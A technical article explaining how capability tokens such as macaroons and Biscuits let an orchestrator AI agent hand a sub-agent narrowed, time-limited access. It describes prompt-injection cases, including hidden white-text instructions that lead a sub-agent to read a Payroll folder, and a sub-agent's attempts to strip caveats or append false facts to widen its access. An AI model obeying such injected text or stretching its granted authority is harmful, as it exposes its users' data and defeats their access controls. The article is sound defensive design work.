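# Capability tokens for AI agents: delegating narrowed, time-limited authority

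## Why agents need authority that can be narrowed

A capability token is a piece of data that lets whoever validly presents it perform certain actions on a computer system, such as reading the files in one folder until noon. With some kinds of token, a program can make a weaker copy that permits fewer actions or expires sooner, and give it to another program without asking the service that created the original. Security engineers use the term "attenuation" for making a token from another one with the same authority or less.

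The idea is older than the web, but AI agents have given it a new use. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, given a goal and some tools, decides what to do next. Agents increasingly work in groups, where one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task among other agents, its sub-agents. The orchestrator may need wide permissions to finish the whole job, while a sub-agent that only summarizes a few documents needs very few.

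### Access lists and capabilities

A system can store permissions with each object it protects, as a list of the people or programs that may use that object. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) call this an access control list in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. To open a file, a program must identify itself, and the system checks whether the program is on the file's list.

The alternative is to give the permission to the caller. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may use the object named on it. The system checks the ticket and does not need to check the presenter's identity.

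With an access list, an administrator can see at a glance who can open a file, and can remove a name. But to share access, someone with the right to edit the list has to add a name. With capabilities, anyone who holds one can pass it on directly, but after a while it may be hard to tell how many copies exist.

The word "capability" in this sense dates from 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT described a hypothetical supervisor, the core program of an operating system. In their design, as the history chapter *Early Capability Architectures* explains, every running computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a stretch of memory, and recorded whether the computation could read, write to, or execute it. A program could start a subordinate program, which began with an empty list. It could then copy entries into that list, but only from its own, and could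 choose which rights to include.

One purpose was debugging. A programmer could run an untested procedure with access to almost nothing, so that a mistake in it would not destroy the programmer's other work. People now want similar protection when they use sub-agents. The University of Chicago's Magic Number Machine, a project that began in 1967 and was never finished, had an instruction for making a new version of a capability with reduced access rights, an operation now called attenuation.

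### From protected memory to tokens

The first computer to run Dennis and Van Horn's operations, a PDP-1 at MIT, kept each program's capabilities in a part of memory that only the operating system could change. Programs could use their capabilities but could not forge new ones. A web service can't protect memory this way on other people's machines, so a capability has to travel as a token, a string of data that anybody can copy or edit, and cryptography has to prevent forgery.

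The issuer is the party that creates the first token, and the holder is the agent or program that has the token. The verifier is the component in front of a tool or file store that checks the token, then allows or refuses the request. It must be able to detect whether anyone has altered the token since the issuer made it.

One way to detect a forged or altered token is a keyed hash. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different string. A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so only someone with the key can work out the right result. The issuer attaches that result to the token. The verifier, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the token if the results differ.

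A digital signature does a similar job to a keyed hash but uses a pair of keys. The issuer signs with a private key that it shares with nobody, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signatures are safer when many services have to check tokens, because any service that can check a keyed hash has the secret key and could use it to make fake tokens. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, use keyed hashes. Biscuits extend the same idea but use signatures.

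Neither technique prevents copying. A bearer token works for anyone who has a copy of it.

### The confused deputy

A classic argument for capabilities comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells "a nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics about its own use, and to let it write them, Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory. That directory also contained the company's billing records.

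A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The customer wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let the request through and the compiler overwrote the bills.

Security engineers now call a program a "confused deputy" if it has its own authority, acts on requests from others, and can be led to use that authority for something the requester could not do directly. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had one authority from Tymshare and another from the customer, and no way to mark which one it was using when it opened a file.

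The obvious fixes did not work well. Making the compiler refuse to write to the billing file would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory, and its programmers could not know which others would be added later. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

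In a capability system, the customer gives the compiler a capability instead of a file name. The capability identifies the output file and carries permission to write to it, so a customer without access to the billing file cannot provide one for that file. The compiler writes the output with the customer's capability and the statistics with its own.

### What is different about AI agents

Hardy's compiler did the same few things every day, so a patient engineer could have found every line of code in which it opened a file. An agent chooses its actions at run time, so nobody can list its exact calls in advance. The easy answer is to give it every permission it could conceivably need.

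Agents also read a lot of text that their owners did not write, such as web pages, emails and comments on code. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model acts on them as though they came from its user. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, described a case from July 2026 in which an attacker's hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could lead a coding agent to fetch sensitive data using the permissions of the developer it worked for.

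Programmers can stop SQL injection, an older, related attack that slips commands into a database query, by sending the commands and the data separately. A language model has no such separation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, explains that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", where a token is a fragment of text, not a permission. Developers can train models to give less weight to instructions in the wrong place, but the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". If that is right, it makes sense to worry less about whether an agent will be fooled and more about what it can reach when that happens.

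Agents also hand work on to tools and to other agents, and two open standards for this have become common. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, data sources and other services. To use a tool, the agent's software sends a request with the tool's name and arguments, such as "search" and the query "otters". Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different makers find one another, hand over tasks and exchange results. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents read before sending it work.

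Both are in wide use. The main software kits for the Model Context Protocol receive close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of its July specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside individual apps, and Celia can pass long-running tasks to them. An agent card can carry a signature that proves whose agent it is, but the signature does not establish what the agent should have permission to do with a particular user's files at a given time.

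### An orchestrator, a sub-agent and two folders

Suppose a company has an orchestrator agent that prepares a management report. It has permission to read and write two folders, Project_X and Payroll, until 17:00. At noon it starts a sub-agent to summarize the documents in Project_X, which should take a few minutes. The sub-agent should be able to read Project_X until 12:10 and do nothing else.

| | Orchestrator has | Sub-agent should get |
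|---|---|---|
| Folders | Project_X and Payroll | Project_X |
| Operations | read and write | read |
| Ends at | 17:00 | 12:10 |

The quickest way to get the sub-agent working is to give it the orchestrator's API key, the secret string a service uses to identify a customer's software. The file service then cannot distinguish between the two agents, so the sub-agent can do everything the orchestrator can, including reading the salaries and overwriting or emptying both folders. The key also keeps working after 12:10, for the rest of the afternoon or even for months if the company never set it to expire.

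Suppose that one of the Project_X documents came from outside the company and contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to open Payroll and add its contents to the summary. If the sub-agent follows the instruction, the key opens the folder. The orchestrator probably should have told the sub-agent to stay out of Payroll, but the model would have to weigh that instruction against the attacker's and might follow the wrong one. If the token only allows reading Project_X, the verifier in front of the files refuses the request, and the hidden text can't influence the verifier because it doesn't read the documents. The hidden text can still spoil the summary or cause other trouble within Project_X, which limiting folder access won't prevent.

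Niyikiza (2026) argues in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, a proposal for a new token format, that a token broad enough for a whole workflow gives an agent in the middle of it more authority than its step needs. An intruder or a prompt injection can exploit the excess authority, and a model that hallucinates can misuse it.

The company could do this with access lists. It would register the sub-agent as a user, add it to the list for Project_X with read permission, and remove it ten minutes later. That is a nuisance for one sub-agent, and if an orchestrator starts hundreds a day, each with a slightly different job, somebody would have to build a service to keep the lists up to date. Another option is to request a narrower token from a central server for every sub-agent, which works as long as the server is reachable at each hand-over.

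### DeepMind's Delegation Capability Tokens

In February 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind suggested in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that agents should make the narrower tokens themselves. Their paper is mostly about broader questions, such as who is responsible for a failure when one agent delegates to another that delegates to a third. But they argue that an agent passing on part of a task should grant access only to the resources that part requires, so that a security breach at the end of the chain doesn't spread. They also point out that an agent may be good at a job but a poor judge of which other agents to trust with it, so a system may need separate rules about which permissions an agent can give away.

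They propose doing this with a Delegation Capability Token, based on macaroons or biscuits. Giving sub-agents raw API keys or open MCP sessions, they write, would break the principle of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Instead, the delegating agent would wrap its credentials for a service in caveats, which are conditions a request must meet. Their example is a token for a Google Drive server that allows only reading, and only in the folder Project X. Any sub-agent that delegated part of its own work could add further caveats.

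The idea is sensible but still undeveloped. The proposal takes up one paragraph, with no protocol or code. The paper includes sample data structures for two related suggestions, on checking finished work and bidding for tasks, but for the token it has only the sentence about the folder. The researchers call their examples "merely illustrative". The sentence also lacks a deadline, so for the summarizing sub-agent it would cover the folder and the operation but not the 12:10 deadline. The researchers also want a token to become invalid when a sub-agent tries to exceed its authority. This goes further than refusing the request, because every verifier would somehow have to learn that the token was no longer valid.

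MCP's access control seems less crude than Tomašev and colleagues suggest when they argue for an addition to it. They call its access "binary", meaning that a caller gets full use of a tool or none, with no built-in way to limit it to reading. But Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that versions before the July 2026 release already supported authorization through OAuth, the common web standard for granting access, and OAuth tokens can carry scopes, labels that limit what a token allows. The July release tightened authorization further, mainly by making it clearer which server issued which credential.

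None of the changes Tabata describes, however, lets an agent use its own token to make a narrower one for someone else. As of June 2026, Niyikiza knew of no OAuth standard that defined a chain of such tokens that a verifier could check without calling a central server.

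## Macaroons: conditions chained with a keyed hash

Macaroons, one of the two designs that Tomašev and colleagues suggest building on, began as an attempt to improve the browser cookie. A website gives a browser a cookie after a login, and anyone who steals the cookie can usually do whatever its owner can. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) described a replacement whose holder can add caveats, or conditions on its use, before passing it on. Its simplest form needs only a keyed hash.

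### Building the chain

HMAC is a standard keyed hash. In the formulas below, it takes a key and then a message, and returns a tag. In the basic design, the same service issues and checks macaroons. In the management report example, this is the company's file service.

When the orchestrator starts work, the file service makes up a secret root key, K, and an identifier, "report-417". It stores K in its database under that identifier, along with the limits of the grant: both folders, reading and writing, until 17:00. (It could also write these limits into the macaroon as caveats.) Then it computes the first tag:

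```
T0 = HMAC(K, "report-417")
```

The orchestrator receives the identifier and T0, but not K. At noon it wants to give the sub-agent less than it has, so it adds three caveats, each time using the old tag as the key for the new one:

```
T1 = HMAC(T0, "folder = Project_X")
T2 = HMAC(T1, "operation = read")
T3 = HMAC(T2, "time < 12:10")
```

It can do this offline, because the calculation needs only T0 and the text of the caveats. The sub-agent receives this:

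```
identifier:  report-417
caveat:      folder = Project_X
caveat:      operation = read
caveat:      time < 12:10
tag:         T3
```

At 12:04 the sub-agent sends a request to read a document in Project_X, with the macaroon attached. The file service looks up K under "report-417" and recomputes all four tags in order. If the last tag matches the T3 in the macaroon, nobody has altered the text. The service also checks the request against every caveat and the limits in its database, and allows it only if they all hold. A request to read Payroll would fail on the folder, a request to overwrite the document would fail on the operation, and a request at 12:11 would be too late.

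These operations are fast. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC, 458 for a signature with RSA, a common public-key method, and 54,000 for generating an RSA key pair. In their test web application, checking a macaroon with four caveats added about half a millisecond to each request. Speed is a weaker argument for using macaroons with agents than for using them on a web page that loads hundreds of images, because a language model takes seconds to decide on its next step and a few signatures would hardly lengthen the wait.

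### Why a caveat stays on

Suppose a hidden instruction misleads the sub-agent into trying to keep its access for the whole afternoon. It can delete the line "time < 12:10", but then it has to supply T2, the tag for the shorter list, which the macaroon doesn't contain. The orchestrator used T2 as the key when it computed T3, and HMAC makes it infeasible to work out the key from the result. Changing "12:10" to "17:00" also fails, because computing the tag for the new text requires T2.

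The sub-agent can still add caveats, using T3 as the key. It could add a caveat that limits access to a single file and pass the result to a sub-agent of its own. If it adds "time < 17:00", the file service will accept the new tag as genuine, but the earlier deadline still applies because every caveat has to hold. Adding "folder = Payroll" produces a macaroon that gives access to no files, since no file is in both folders at the top level.

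This protection fails if the sub-agent can get an earlier macaroon. The orchestrator still has the one with T0, which it needs for the rest of the report. If it has saved that macaroon in a log or on a disk that the sub-agent can read, the sub-agent can use it instead of its own. pypitoken is a library for editing upload tokens for PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Its *Discussions* notes suggest that users consider deleting the original token as soon as they have made and stored a narrower copy. An orchestrator with more work to hand out can't do that, and whether a parent token should stay valid after a hand-over was still in dispute in 2026.

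### When a person has to approve

The file service can check a folder name or the time by itself, but it can't check some other conditions. Suppose the report needs the company's total salary bill. A second sub-agent would have to read Payroll, and the orchestrator will allow that only if the finance manager agrees. The file service has no way to find out whether the manager has agreed.

Birgisson and colleagues address this with the third-party caveat, which the verifier accepts only together with a second macaroon, called a discharge, from another service. Here that would be an approval service that messages the finance manager and waits for a reply.

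The orchestrator first adds ordinary caveats for the folder and the operation. Call the tag at that point T. It then picks a random key, C, and encrypts it twice:

```
ticket    = Encrypt(A, C + "Finance manager approves reading Payroll")
challenge = Encrypt(T, C)
N         = HMAC(T, challenge + ticket)
```

The orchestrator shares key A with the approval service, which can therefore open the ticket. The file service can open the challenge because it obtains T when it recomputes the chain. The sub-agent receives the ticket, the challenge and the new tag N, but has neither A nor T, so it can't extract C. The names "ticket" and "challenge" come from *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* (Ptacek, 2024), an account of the token system at the cloud hosting company Fly.io. The original names were "caveat identifier" and "verification-key identifier", which Ptacek calls "self-evidently bad".

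The sub-agent sends the ticket to the approval service, which opens it and shows the request to the finance manager. If the manager agrees, the service makes the discharge, with C as its root key and the ticket as its identifier. It can add caveats of its own, such as a deadline:

```
D0 = HMAC(C, ticket)
D1 = HMAC(D0, "time < 12:20")
```

Before sending its request, the sub-agent binds the discharge to the main macaroon by replacing D1 with a hash of D1 and N together. The file service recomputes the main chain, decrypts the challenge with T to get C, recomputes the discharge from C, and checks the binding, all without needing to contact the approval service.

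Without the binding, a dishonest service could trick the sub-agent into sending it the discharge, then use that discharge with another macaroon that contained the same caveat. But the binding ties the discharge to a macaroon, not to a single request, so one approval lets the sub-agent read Payroll any number of times until 12:20.

An orchestrator that adds such a caveat does not restrict itself. It chose C, so it could make the discharge without asking anyone, and it still has the parent macaroon. If the company wants the orchestrator to need approval too, the file service has to put the caveat on the first macaroon and keep C secret from the orchestrator.

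The ticket's wording is another weak point, because the orchestrator writes it and the file service never reads it. After a prompt injection, an orchestrator could ask the manager to approve reading Project_X and attach that ticket to a macaroon for Payroll. The approval service can prevent this by adding the caveat "folder = Project_X" to the discharge, to record what the manager approved. The file service also enforces the discharge's caveats, so it would refuse to open Payroll.

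People had used third-party caveats for approvals before anyone applied them to AI agents. Madden's *Macaroon access tokens for OAuth* proposed them for authorizing individual transactions. Ptacek describes a Slack bot that takes tickets and issues discharges. Fly.io's platform contains no code for Slack, and the bot could apply any rules its owner chose, such as checking who was asking and at what time of day.

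### Anyone who can check can forge

A verifier needs the root key to recompute the chain, so anyone who can verify a macaroon can also generate one, as Ptacek points out. Other keyed hashes have the same weakness.

That does no harm while the file service is the only verifier, because it already controls the files. It matters when several services check tokens from one issuer. If the company's calendar and file store shared a root key, an intruder in the calendar could forge a macaroon for Payroll. Giving each service its own key prevents this, but the orchestrator then needs a separate macaroon for each service it uses.

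Another solution is to have one well-guarded service check every tag. Fly.io has thousands of servers and did not want all of them to be able to make tokens. Ptacek's *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025) describes the program of about 5,000 lines that holds its root keys, on isolated machines in the United States, Europe and Australia. Other servers send macaroons there to have the tag checked, and then check the caveats themselves. The Snap Store, which distributes software for Ubuntu and other Linux systems, also has a central address for checking macaroons. According to Snapcraft's *Macaroons*, the reply states whether the macaroon is valid and which permissions it carries.

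Central checking makes requests depend on the network, which Ptacek calls "painful" when the nearest checker is across an ocean. Fly.io avoids most of these calls by caching results. A server that has cached a valid macaroon can continue the chain from that macaroon's tag, so it can check any narrower macaroon made from it without another call. Over 98% of Fly.io's checks need no call to the central service. An agent system might have a lower rate, because a server that had never received the orchestrator's own macaroon would have to call the service to check each new sub-agent's.

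A service with the root key can also remove caveats, as Fly.io's key service does. A customer's macaroon expires and has a third-party caveat that requires a login, but nobody is there to log in when a server has to restart the customer's app at night. So the key service accepts a macaroon with proof of a login and returns a new one without the login caveat or the expiry date. The program that receives the new macaroon can then add a caveat tying it to one machine, so a stolen copy won't work elsewhere.

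Birgisson and colleagues also sketched a version with public-key signatures, the route that biscuits take.

### What a caveat means, and who wrote it

The chain protects the text of a caveat but doesn't define what it means. The file service's programmers have to decide whether "folder = Project_X" includes a shortcut in that folder to a document in Payroll, and which time zone "12:10" refers to. Birgisson and colleagues left such questions to each service, which kept the design simple. They also thought services would need a shared library of common caveats, such as expiry times.

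Macaroons were never standardized. Madden (2024) gives this as a reason not to use them, along with a de facto standard library that is "quirky, not widely liked". Fly.io wrote its own implementation because the existing open-source one treated caveats as arbitrary strings, and Fly.io's engineers wanted them to be unambiguous. PyPI also uses fixed formats for caveats. Each caveat is a short list that starts with a number for its type. The number 0 is followed by a pair of dates, and 1 by a list of project names.

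A verifier may also receive a caveat its programmers never planned for. If the orchestrator adds "max_files = 5" and the file service has no rule for it, ignoring the caveat would give the sub-agent more authority than the orchestrator intended. Ubuntu's login service was adding undocumented caveats to its discharge macaroons, so a program that checked them could not be sure of recognizing every caveat. In *It would be nice if the first-party caveats added to discharge macaroons*, a bug report about the service, Hilton argues that the safest course is to reject the macaroon. But rejection can stop an agent in the middle of a task without giving it any way to find out why.

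Macaroons can also become more powerful without any change to their text. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Its old macaroons might have no caveat about operations, because reading was the only one, and they would now allow deletion. The service can refuse to accept old macaroons for new operations, or put a version number in each macaroon. In the running example, the caveat "operation = read" already blocks deletion, while "operation is not write" would have allowed it.

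The opposite mistake is checking for a caveat that the token doesn't contain. Synapse, a server program for the Matrix chat network, had a setting that was supposed to make access tokens expire. It made the server enforce a "time" caveat, but its access tokens never contained one, so the setting did nothing.

A macaroon also doesn't prove who added a caveat, because anyone with the current tag can add one, and the new tag is the same whoever computes it. In *A project using Macaroons*, a discussion on the macaroons mailing list, a developer describes a "comment/blame" caveat, which is always true and is only copied into the server's log. A sub-agent could add one that named the orchestrator instead of itself. This can't widen anyone's access, but it makes macaroons poor evidence after an incident. If someone has read the salaries, the company will need other records to find out which agent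 passed the access on.

### Macaroons in use outside AI

PyPI stores a key and a user for each macaroon it issues. When someone uploads a package, PyPI checks the macaroon's tag and caveats, then checks whether the user still has the right to upload to that project. Birgisson and colleagues called macaroons credentials rather than capabilities because of extra checks like this, which mean that a valid macaroon is necessary but may not be enough.

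PyPI chose macaroons partly because any holder can narrow one, according to the post announcing *Pypitoken*. Few people seem to do so. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked passwords and keys, decoded 3,714 leaked PyPI tokens, which requires no key because caveats are plain text. About three quarters covered a user's whole account or had no real restriction. Nearly all the rest covered particular projects, a limit that PyPI's website can apply when it creates the token. GitGuardian's categories include no tokens with date limits, though PyPI would enforce a date limit if a user added one. People who leak tokens may be more careless than average, so the figures probably overstate the problem. Still, 62 of the tokens worked and gave access to 125 projects.

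PyPI's website is part of the reason. As of October 2022 it offered no way to set a date limit, so users had to add one with separate software. Its list of tokens didn't show restrictions users had added themselves, and cancelling a token cancelled every narrower copy made from it.

Fly.io's customers can edit their macaroons too, and mostly don't. In Ptacek's words, "users don't really take advantage of token features."

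The Matrix server Synapse began using macaroons as access tokens in 2015 but also required every token to be in its database. The developer richvdh (2019) explained that this made much of the security redundant and third-party caveats unusable. By then, Synapse had already stopped checking the caveats. Other reasons richvdh gave for replacing macaroons were that they were long, at about 260 bytes, that creating them took processor time, and that "it's generally confusing". The developers set the change aside for a while because another part of their system relied on the old format, then switched to random strings of about 45 bytes in May 2021. Old macaroons were still around in January 2025, when reivilibre (2025), in *Recognise macaroons as access tokens from Synapse*, was adding support for them to a newer Matrix login service.

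Fly.io also needs a database, and Ptacek warns other operators to expect the same. But its database is tiny. It stores one key per customer organization and a list of cancelled tokens, with no record of the narrower copies that holders make. Synapse didn't get this benefit because it kept a record of every token. The comparison suggests that macaroons are worth the trouble only where somebody makes narrower copies or uses third-party caveats.

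Ubuntu's Snap Store uses third-party caveats for logging in. Ubuntu's *API authentication* describes the steps for an administrator's program. The store issues a macaroon with a caveat for Ubuntu's login service. The program sends that service the caveat's identifier with the user's email address, password and, if the account requires it, a one-time code, so the store never handles the password. The service returns a discharge. The program binds the discharge to the original macaroon and sends both with each request. When the discharge expires, the program fetches a new one and keeps the original macaroon.

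The Snap Store's engineers also found that information in a long-lived macaroon can become outdated. In 2022, Manrique reported in *User data in dashboard is updated from data contained in macaroons* that a user had changed their display name and an automated job with an older macaroon had then changed it back. The macaroon contained the name from the day the store issued it, and the store's software copied that name into the user's profile. The orchestrator's macaroon could become outdated in the same way if, for example, it listed the members of a project team and some of them had left by the afternoon.

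The most encouraging results come from Fly.io's internal use of macaroons. Its programs narrow tokens far more than its customers do, for instance by locking them to particular machines. An intruder who takes over one physical server gets only the tokens that server has used. Ptacek wrote in 2025 that the token system had gone more than a year without an incident that needed intervention. This is a company's account of its own system, and Ptacek, who had pushed for macaroons, admits to leaving out most of the "downsides and warts". But agents probably resemble Fly.io's servers more than its customers, because an orchestrator's software can add caveats at every hand-over, which people rarely bother to do manually.

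## Biscuits: signed blocks and logical checks

A holder can narrow a biscuit offline, as with a macaroon, but a biscuit is protected by signatures instead of a keyed hash. The design started at Clever Cloud, a hosting company, and is now an open-source project at the Eclipse Foundation. Its designers also wanted to improve on the macaroon's caveats. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that "a caveat is basically a byte array", so every service has to invent its own way to write and test conditions. Biscuits include a small logic language for this.

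The current version of the format is 3.3. The main library, written in Rust, has supported it since release 6.0.0 in June 2025. The Eclipse Foundation's project statistics page, *Eclipse Biscuit*, listed no newer release of the library in November 2026, though 19 people had made 317 changes to the project's code in the previous year.

### A chain of throwaway keys

A biscuit is a list of blocks. The issuer writes the first, called the authority block, which sets out what the token allows. Each later holder can append a block that restricts the token further.

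The issuer has a permanent pair of keys, the root keys. Call the public one P0 and the private one S0. For each new token the issuer also generates a random pair, P1 and S1, and signs the authority block together with P1:

```
sig0 = Sign(S0, authority block + P1)
```

The orchestrator receives the block, P1, the signature and the private key S1. To append a block of its own, it generates another random pair, P2 and S2, and signs with S1:

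```
sig1 = Sign(S1, orchestrator's block + P2)
```

It then gives the sub-agent this token:

```
authority block         P1    sig0
orchestrator's block    P2    sig1
newest private key:     S2
```

The sub-agent can use S2 to append another block without contacting anyone. It can't remove the orchestrator's block, because the shorter token would have to end with S1, which the orchestrator left out. Rewriting the block would also require S1.

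A verifier needs only P0. It uses P0 to check sig0, which proves that the issuer signed the authority block and P1. It then uses P1 to check sig1, and finally confirms that S2 is the private key for P2.

The token contains the newest private key, so anyone who copies the token also gets the key. A biscuit is therefore still a bearer token, despite its signatures. The orchestrator also has to keep its own, wider token away from the sub-agent, as it would with a macaroon.

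A holder can seal a biscuit to stop anyone from appending more blocks. To do this, the holder signs the last block again with the newest private key, then replaces that key in the token with the signature. A sub-agent with a sealed token can still pass the whole token to another agent, but it can't narrow the token's authority first. Sealing is therefore probably a bad choice when the sub-agent may need to delegate part of its work.

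### Verifying without being able to forge

Any service that can check a macaroon's tag can also make new macaroons. With biscuits, the company can give P0 to its file service, its calendar and even a contractor's server. An intruder who finds P0 can use it to check tokens but not to sign an authority block. S0 can stay on a single well-guarded machine, and the other servers don't have to call that machine for each request, as Fly.io's servers sometimes do.

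Each verifier still needs the right public key. If an attacker can replace P0 in the file service's settings, the service will accept tokens the attacker has signed. An attacker who breaks into the calendar could also copy the tokens that agents present there and try them on the file service, so a token meant for one service should contain a condition limiting it to that service.

### Facts, rules, checks and policies

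The logic language is a version of Datalog, in which a program consists of facts and of rules for deriving more facts. A fact is a name followed by one or more values:

```
right("Project_X", "read");
```

Datalog attaches no meaning to the word "right". The company's programmers decide that this fact lets the token's holder read files in Project_X.

A rule derives new facts from existing ones. Names that start with a dollar sign are variables:

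```
right($f, "read") <- folder($f), owner("research", $f);
```

The part after the arrow is the condition, and the comma means "and". If the request concerns a folder and the research department owns that folder, the token allows reading it. Suppose the verifier supplies the facts `folder("Project_X")` and `owner("research", "Project_X")`. The logic engine replaces `$f` with "Project_X" and adds the fact `right("Project_X", "read")`. It keeps applying rules until they produce no new facts.

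An issuer could put this one rule in a token instead of listing a hundred folders. The verifier would look up the owner for each request, so the access the token grants would change when a folder's owner changed. That would avoid the Snap Store's problem with old names stored in macaroons.

A check is a condition that must hold, and does the job of a caveat:

```
check if operation("read");
check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-07T12:10:00Z;
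```

A check succeeds if the engine finds facts that match it. The deadline includes a date and a time zone ("Z" means UTC), so it avoids the ambiguity of a macaroon caveat that gives only "12:10".

Policies begin with "allow if" or "deny if", and only the verifier can write them. The verifier tries them in order and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it refuses the request.

### The management report as a biscuit

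Suppose it is 7 December 2026 and the company works on UTC. The issuer gives the orchestrator a token with this authority block:

```
right("Project_X", "read");
right("Project_X", "write");
right("Payroll", "read");
right("Payroll", "write");
check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-07T17:00:00Z;
```

At noon the orchestrator appends a block for the sub-agent:

```
check if folder("Project_X");
check if operation("read");
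check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-07T12:10:00Z;
```

At 12:04 the sub-agent tries to read a document in Project_X. The file service verifies the signatures, then adds its own facts about the request and its policy:

```
folder("Project_X");
operation("read");
time(2026-12-07T12:04:00Z);

allow if folder($f), operation($op), right($f, $op);
```

All four checks in the token succeed. The policy also matches, with "Project_X" for `$f` and "read" for `$op`, because the authority block contains `right("Project_X", "read")`. The file service opens the document.

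A minute later the sub-agent follows a hidden instruction and asks to read Payroll. The file service now supplies `folder("Payroll")`, and the orchestrator's check on the folder fails.

| | Read Project_X at 12:04 | Read Payroll at 12:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17:00 | succeeds | succeeds |
| Folder is Project_X | succeeds | fails |
| Operation is read | succeeds | succeeds |
| Before 12:10 | succeeds | succeeds |
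| Policy | matches | matches |
| Result | allowed | refused |

The policy matches even for Payroll, because the sub-agent's token still contains the whole authority block. Narrowing only adds conditions, so an engineer who reads just the first block will overestimate what the token allows. The sub-agent can also see which rights the orchestrator has.

*Biscuit authentication and authorization token*, the Eclipse Foundation's documentation for the Rust library, gives a similar example. Its token lists four rights over three files and takes up 249 bytes. A holder then appends a block that allows only reading one of the files, which increases the size to 385 bytes. With the new token, the library accepts a request to read that file and refuses requests to write to it or to read a different one.

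The library returns a list of any checks that fail. A service could pass this list to the agent to explain why it had to stop.

Checks also handle caveats that the verifier's programmers never planned for. Suppose the orchestrator adds `check if file_count($n), $n <= 5`, but the file service has never supplied a `file_count` fact. The engine finds no matching fact, so the check fails and the service refuses the request. Version 3.3 added the opposite kind of check, `reject if`, which refuses a request when matching facts exist. `reject if label("confidential")` therefore has no effect at a service that doesn't supply labels.

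### Why an added fact gives nothing

An appended block can contain facts and rules as well as checks, which looks dangerous. The misled sub-agent could append this:

```
right("Payroll", "read");
```

It has S2, so it can sign the block correctly, and the file service will accept the signatures. But the new fact gives it no access.

The engine records where each fact came from. According to the Biscuit specification, the verifier's checks and policies can normally use only facts from the authority block and from the verifier itself. A check in an appended block can also use facts from its own block, but not facts from other appended blocks.

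In the running example, the authority block already contains the right to read Payroll, and the orchestrator's check keeps the sub-agent out. A token whose authority block covers only Project_X shows the effect of the scoping rule more clearly. If a holder of that token appended the Payroll fact and asked to read the folder, the file service's policy could not use the fact because it was in an appended block. The policy wouldn't match, and the service would refuse the request.

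A cleverer attack targets the orchestrator's check. The sub-agent could append `folder("Project_X")` and then ask for Payroll, hoping the false fact will satisfy the check. But the orchestrator's check can't use facts from the sub-agent's block either. For the same reason, the sub-agent can't extend its deadline by appending a false time, such as `time(2026-12-07T12:05:00Z)` at three in the afternoon.

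Rules don't provide a way around this. When a rule produces a fact, the engine records the rule's block and the origins of all the facts the rule used. If any of these is outside the set a policy can use, the policy ignores the new fact.

In Biscuit, a block that tries to widen its access still has valid signatures, but the logic makes its added facts useless. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, an agent protocol that builds on Biscuit, writes instead that such a block "fails cryptographic verification". A verifier that checked the signatures and then gathered rights from every block would let the sub-agent into Payroll. docs.rs' *biscuit-auth 6.0.0* has two similar functions for looking up facts. "query" normally returns those from the authority block and the verifier, while "query_all" includes facts from all the blocks. A programmer who used "query_all" to decide what to allow would lose the protection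 against added facts.

### Approvals signed by someone else

Sometimes a verifier should accept a fact from outside the authority block. In the earlier example, a second sub-agent needs the total salary bill from Payroll, and the finance manager has to approve. A biscuit can carry that approval in a third-party block, which has an extra signature from a named outside key.

The orchestrator appends these checks for the second sub-agent:

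```
check if folder("Payroll");
check if operation("read");
check if approved("Payroll") trusting ed25519/APPROVAL_KEY;
```

APPROVAL_KEY stands for the approval service's public key, and Ed25519 is the signature method. "Trusting" lets this one check use facts from blocks signed with that key.

The sub-agent takes the newest public key from its token and sends it to the approval service with a description of what it wants. It doesn't send the token, so the service can't use it. If the manager agrees, the service signs this block and sends it back:

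```
approved("Payroll");
check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-07T12:20:00Z;
```

The sub-agent signs the block with the newest private key, as usual, and appends it to its token. The file service checks both signatures and finds the approval. It also enforces the new deadline, because every block's checks must succeed.

With a biscuit, the orchestrator needs only the approval service's public key, so it can't fake an approval. With a macaroon, it could make the discharge itself because it had to share a secret key with the service. The signed fact also names the folder, so a sub-agent that got approval for Project_X couldn't use it for Payroll. As with a macaroon, the orchestrator itself needs approval only if the issuer puts the check in the first block.

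An approval should work only with the token the service issued it for. In the older format, the approval service's signature covered the public key from the previous block, so a holder could use the same key pair in two tokens and move the approval between them. The newer format also ties the approval to the previous block's signature, which differs from token to token. In the code published by the Eclipse Foundation, the Rust library rejects the older format unless a programmer calls a function whose name begins with "unsafe".

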